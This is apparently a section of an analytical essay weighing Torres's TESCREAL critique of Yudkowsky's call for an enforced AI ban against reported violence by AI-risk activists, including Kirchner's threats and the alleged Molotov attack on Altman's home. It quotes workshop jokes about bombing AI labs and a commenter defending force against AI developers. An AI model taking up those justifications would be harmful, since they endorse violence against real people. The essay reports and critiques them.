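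### Is the dispute about facts?

Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might cause extinction within thirty years. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes in Asterisk. No large group of people has reshaped their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous AI because of all the digital minds at stake. Most people who worry about dangerous AI expect it well before 2100.

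Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for arguments for doing something terrible in return for a minute chance of an enormous benefit. According to Brennan, TESCREALists generally regard these arguments as unwelcome paradoxes and keep looking for a good answer to them. They also talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once it leads to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan sensibly defends this refusal on the grounds that human reasoning is fallible, so a person who has concluded that some genocide is justified is far more likely to be mistaken than right.

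This is a good reply to Häggström's example. It also somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's case, since leaders who have convinced themselves to bomb a nuclear power could be mistaken in the same way, however confident he is.

Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled place to stop, and that everyone "shifts uncomfortably" when asked how they chose theirs. This concession strongly supports Torres's case, because a movement that relies on its members' good sense to stop in time has no rule to offer those who lack it.

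Philosophy is also more relevant than Brennan claims, as their own discussion of climate change shows. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at 1 in 1,000. Brennan says that someone who isn't a longtermist should perhaps give climate change a bit more priority, while a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on airplanes. The two reach very different policies from the same estimate. The choice between these philosophies makes little difference to the airstrike at Yudkowsky's 95 percent, but it is decisive at 1 in 1,000.

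### Ranking outcomes and endorsing actions

In *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023), published shortly after the TIME essay, AI researcher Richard Ngo offers a different explanation for the outrage. He distinguishes two habits of conversation. On LessWrong and in much of philosophy, people follow "decoupling" norms and consider a claim apart from what it might imply. A philosopher can say that a child's accidental death is worse than the murder of an old person without anyone thinking they are recommending murder. In politics, people follow "contextualizing" norms and expect a speaker to deal with the implications. If a politician says that one outcome is worse than a war, listeners may reasonably conclude that the politician would start the war to prevent it.

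Ngo lists several reasons why someone could believe the first and refuse the second. They might think it wrong to start wars at all, or fear that endorsing one war makes others more likely. They might have the power to start a war only because people trusted them not to. They might also know that many others disagree about the facts or have different values. If everyone who felt certain acted alone, they would all be worse off than if they had held back. He advises people used to decoupling to spell out such limits when they speak in public.

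This is a good defence of the deleted post, where Yudkowsky only compared outcomes, but it helps the essay much less, because there he asked governments to act. Ngo's last reason counts against part of the plan, since a country may stay outside the treaty because it disagrees about the danger. Yudkowsky would answer that a broad alliance is not one person acting alone, and Ngo regards widely supported international force as much less taboo than violence by individuals.

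Some readers disagreed with Ngo in the comments. One did not think norms were the issue, because many people can't keep a complicated conditional in mind and replace it with a cruder sentence. This commenter thought readers needed some background on deterrence to understand what Yudkowsky wrote about nuclear war, and that he could have supplied it only with a small lecture on international relations. Someone replied that Yudkowsky could easily have avoided much of the confusion, because five minutes' thought would have shown him which sentences would cause trouble, and "some risk" of a nuclear exchange could mean almost anything. Another reader thought that many critics had understood the essay well but were less sure of doom than Yudkowsky, so they would not go as far to prevent it.

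That last explanation fits Torres best. They noted that Yudkowsky wanted only conventional first strikes, and objected anyway.

### The argument over the label

Torres uses the TESCREAL label to connect Yudkowsky's plan with Bostrom's numbers, and critics have attacked the label. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls it "highly polemical" and complains that it leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. He blames Torres and Gebru for the lack of serious academic discussion, because they "attack anyone who disagrees with them" on social media. Torres replies that the concept is fairly new and increasingly used. Torres adds that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement this powerful and often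 racist.

Brennan objects more specifically to Torres grouping Yudkowsky with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster. By Brennan's account, Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone, or make them immortal and build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that would capture a star's energy. Brennan finds it dishonest to treat these views as the same.

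Brennan concedes some resemblance, joking that Lutherans hate nobody so much as a different kind of Lutheran. In Asterisk, they say the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without stating them, for example that human minds are not unique and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding the rest. They write that it is not unusual for an effective altruist to worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

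That objection matters for Yudkowsky's proposal because a government could adopt the ban and the airstrikes without sharing his hopes for the future. Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and has no wish for a posthuman world.

The label has also led to an argument about what extinction means. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", so by his definition it could survive the death of the last *Homo sapiens*. Torres therefore suggests that one might classify versions of the TESCREAL ideologies as "pro-extinctionist". Brennan objects to this description of Yudkowsky, whom they call "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Brennan told Religion News Service that Torres may believe a digital copy with Brennan's memories and personality would not be Brennan, but that Torres's vitriol on the subject is unenlightening. The scenario Yudkowsky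 described in TIME does not include digital copies of people.

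## Did such warnings lead to violence, as Torres feared?

In the August 2023 Truthdig article, Torres wrote that the results could be very harmful if political leaders, "or perhaps some lone wolves", took Yudkowsky's words seriously. Torres expected the danger to come from believers in the TESCREAL ideologies who would do almost anything to protect the utopia they hoped for. Since then, callers have told police that one opponent of AI was threatening to murder OpenAI's staff, and prosecutors have charged another with attempted murder after an attack on the home of the company's chief executive.

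### The evidence in 2023

In February 2023, someone sent Torres the minutes of an invitation-only workshop on AI safety in Berkeley in late 2022. Under a heading about building safe AI before unsafe AI kills everyone, a participant had suggested "be Ted Kaczynski", a reference to the American who mailed bombs to scientists and others from a cabin in Montana. A later entry proposed mailing bombs to DeepMind and OpenAI, ending with "lol". Another read "We kill all AI researchers." Participants noted that such plans could be "harmful for AI governance", and that a world without AGI would miss out on a lot of good things.

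Torres conceded that it was unclear how serious the participants were, but thought the discussion showed that talk of violence was becoming normal. One set of minutes is weak evidence for that, especially when it includes a "lol". The objections Torres quotes are about the consequences of murder rather than its wrongness, which is a little chilling, though people rarely write down what they think is obvious. The workshop took place months before the TIME essay, so the essay cannot have inspired it. Torres blamed Yudkowsky partly because of his standing among AI safety researchers. Yudkowsky's institute was not directly involved, although he reportedly went to an afterparty.

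Yudkowsky's own words are better evidence. Someone asked him whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan center that was studying pathogens in 2019. He put the chance that its researchers had caused the pandemic at roughly 50 percent. He said that if he could bomb it secretly, he probably would, "and then throw up a lot". He would not do it openly, because nobody would know his reason and it would hurt his credibility on AGI.

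The question was hypothetical, and Yudkowsky was imagining a time machine that let him act on what he knew about the pandemic. Even so, he was describing secret, unlawful violence by one person on roughly even odds, and he ruled out doing it openly because it would hurt his reputation. This fits badly with the distinction between lawful force and violence in his notes on the TIME essay. Torres's accusation that he sent mixed messages is fair on this point.

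Torres also told The Guardian that the TIME essay "sets a precedent". The newspaper wrongly paraphrased Yudkowsky as calling for the use of nuclear weapons. The worry about a precedent makes more sense for governments, since Yudkowsky was appealing to them, than for a lone attacker, who would find little in the essay to imitate.

### Sam Kirchner

Sam Kirchner co-founded Stop AI, the group that Torres cited as an ally in October 2025. He and his co-founder had previously been involved in PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most dangerous AI. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American sister organisation, threw them out because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. Stop AI was nonviolent too, and Kirchner had often publicly said he was committed to nonviolence.

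In November 2025, according to Stop AI, Kirchner assaulted another member who would not give him access to the group's money. City Journal reports that he wanted the money to buy a weapon. He told the member, Matthew Hall, that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me", according to Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*, which draws on an article in The Atlantic. Kirchner then vanished from his apartment. Callers warned San Francisco police that he had threatened to buy powerful weapons and kill people at OpenAI, and OpenAI locked down its offices in the city. Techdirt quotes a Wired report that OpenAI told employees to remove their badges as they left and to avoid clothes with its logo.

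OpenAI's security team saw no sign of an attack under way. According to City Journal, it was unclear whether Kirchner was the man in an emergency call about threats near one of the offices. Members of Stop AI thought he was probably hiding, hurt and embarrassed, and they worried more about his safety than anyone else's. He was still missing in mid-April 2026, when Goldman wrote about the case.

Torres, who knew Kirchner, told The Atlantic that they had been worried about people in AI safety resorting to violence. Torres said that someone with an apocalyptic mindset can sincerely commit to nonviolence, but that the mindset inclines people to think that "maybe any measure might be justifiable".

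That is a reasonable account of what may have happened to Kirchner, but it differs from the one Torres gave in 2023. Torres warned then about the crimes people commit on a "march to utopia." People can have an apocalyptic mindset without believing in a utopia, and Stop AI does not promise one. It wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Torres does. So the first person who seemed to fit the prediction came from the part of the movement closest to Torres's position.

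### The attack on Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire on top of the driveway gate, and nobody was hurt. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Security staff there said he had told them he wanted to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

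*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) describes a document that police say the suspect was carrying. According to the criminal complaint, he discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". He allegedly added that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". Prosecutors say he also listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

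He faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that at the bail hearing that followed, his lawyer, Diamond Ward, described him as a community college student and pizzeria worker with no criminal history. She said that his mental health had declined, and that he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis and started seeing a psychiatrist in February. His mother had moved to support him through the case. The prosecutor replied that he had spent weeks planning the attack, and had rented a car, obtained a gun and driven to California. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill, but kept him in custody to protect the public.

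Ward attributed the attack to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" (Newsday, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she also told journalists that the defendant had a history of autism and mental illness, and accused prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case to please a billionaire.

In July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that he had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion (treatment instead of ordinary prosecution), but that the defence was not pursuing it for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. He was still awaiting trial in July, so no jury had considered the allegations about his actions or motives.

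### Who is to blame?

Moreno-Gama had been in contact with both activist groups. PauseAI said he joined its public forum about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to Stop AI, he introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him it would, and he stopped posting.

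Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. So did the Future of Life Institute, which organised the six-month letter and is PauseAI's largest single funder. Stop AI's answer to him and Elmore's expulsion of Kirchner count against Torres's claim that talk of violence was becoming normal, at least in groups that campaign in public. But a forum rule removes only the talk, and the man who asked about violence went elsewhere. Torres called such people "lone wolves".

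Marc Andreessen blamed people who warn about AI risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised them in her newsletter AI Panic, gave Goldman a fuller argument. She said nobody should be surprised if somebody takes extreme action when Yudkowsky and others keep insisting that extinction is imminent. Young, anxious followers looking for a purpose can become radicalised, she said, even if nobody explicitly calls for violence.

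Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote a book about anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily confuse violent enemies of technology with campaigners for regulation or a pause. He thought it was wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and dangerous to dismiss them. The Luddites, English textile workers of the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about the machines that were disrupting their lives.

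Weiss-Blatt's explanation is plausible, but it would make many people responsible. Torres has also warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. Futurism points out that Altman himself can sound like a doomer, as can Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If a frightening forecast is enough for blame, it is hard to see why only the people who want to stop AI should be blamed. Lubrano's distinction is more useful, although it doesn't settle whether the fear itself can push an unstable person towards violence.

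### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky responded to the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He repeats that lawful force differs from violence because people can learn the rules and avoid it, but he mostly argues on practical grounds that attacking people in the AI industry would not stop superintelligence.

He writes that a ban has to work everywhere because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in California just as surely. Removing one person, he argues, would achieve almost nothing. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5 percent of humanity. Violence would also lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, whose support a treaty needs. He compares violence to killing puppies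 to cure a child's cancer, since the puppies have nothing to do with the cancer, however certain the diagnosis.

He also objects to the idea that believing in the danger commits a person to violence. In 1945, many people feared that the spread of nuclear weapons would lead to a war that killed their families. They worked on treaties, which slowed the spread, instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove that their fear was sincere.

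This is a strong argument against what Moreno-Gama allegedly did, but it depends on violence being useless. Readers who replied to the essay were less sure of that than Yudkowsky was. One thought the puppies were a poor comparison, because an attacker probably sees Altman as one of the causes of the race and hopes to gain time by removing him. Another suggested that an attacker might want to frighten other executives. A third, who had reviewed research on protests, was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work but only 40 percent confident that they backfire.

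One reply went further, disputing Yudkowsky's assumption that only states can use force legitimately and citing Parliament's war against Charles I. The commenter wrote that people who have no other recourse will try to defend themselves, and that one should "neither expect nor hope" that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. This is the inference Torres worried about, and the commenter drew it just after reading Yudkowsky's case against it. Others argued with the comment, however, and a single comment is weak evidence about a movement.

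The Wuhan remark also makes the practical argument less reassuring, because Yudkowsky expected a secret bombing to work in that hypothetical and said he would probably do it. In the 2026 essay he gives moral reasons as well, and writes that he wants Altman to have no fear of "fire in the night". But he relies on the practical case because he thinks it will also reach people whom morality does not persuade. That may be the right argument to make to a potential attacker, but only if the attacker agrees with him about what works.

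### Extinction or a lost utopia?

The limited evidence about the two men's motives suggests that they feared for people now alive. According to The Atlantic, Kirchner often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about "our impending extinction". He may also have had other hopes for the future, which so short a phrase from a complaint cannot rule out, but there is no sign that either man was defending trillions of digital people.

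Torres was right that someone frightened of AI might turn violent, but the reported motives fit the simpler explanation Torres gave The Atlantic better than the argument about utopian reasoning in Truthdig. A person who expects AI to kill his family soon has a motive for violence whether or not he hopes for a utopia.

Tracing either case to the TIME essay is harder still. The essay appeared three years before the attack on Altman's home, and anyone worried about AI in 2026 had also heard warnings from researchers, activists and the companies themselves. The New Yorker had published a long investigation of Altman only days before the attack. A writer in The Spectator described Moreno-Gama's writing as Yudkowsky "with every caveat deleted". Even if that description is good, Moreno-Gama could have picked up the ideas from many people, and the resemblance does not show that he would have left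 Altman alone if he had never encountered those ideas.

Two cases are also too few to show that people who believe these warnings are unusually violent. Showing that would require knowing how many people believe them, and how often people of the same age with similar illnesses commit violence for other reasons. Psychosis and ideology can both be part of the explanation, since what a person in crisis fears may come from what he has been reading. The warnings might then have influenced whom Moreno-Gama attacked more than whether he attacked anyone, which would still be serious for Altman's family. Trial evidence about what he read and how his illness developed could reveal much more about this than the few public lines from his document.
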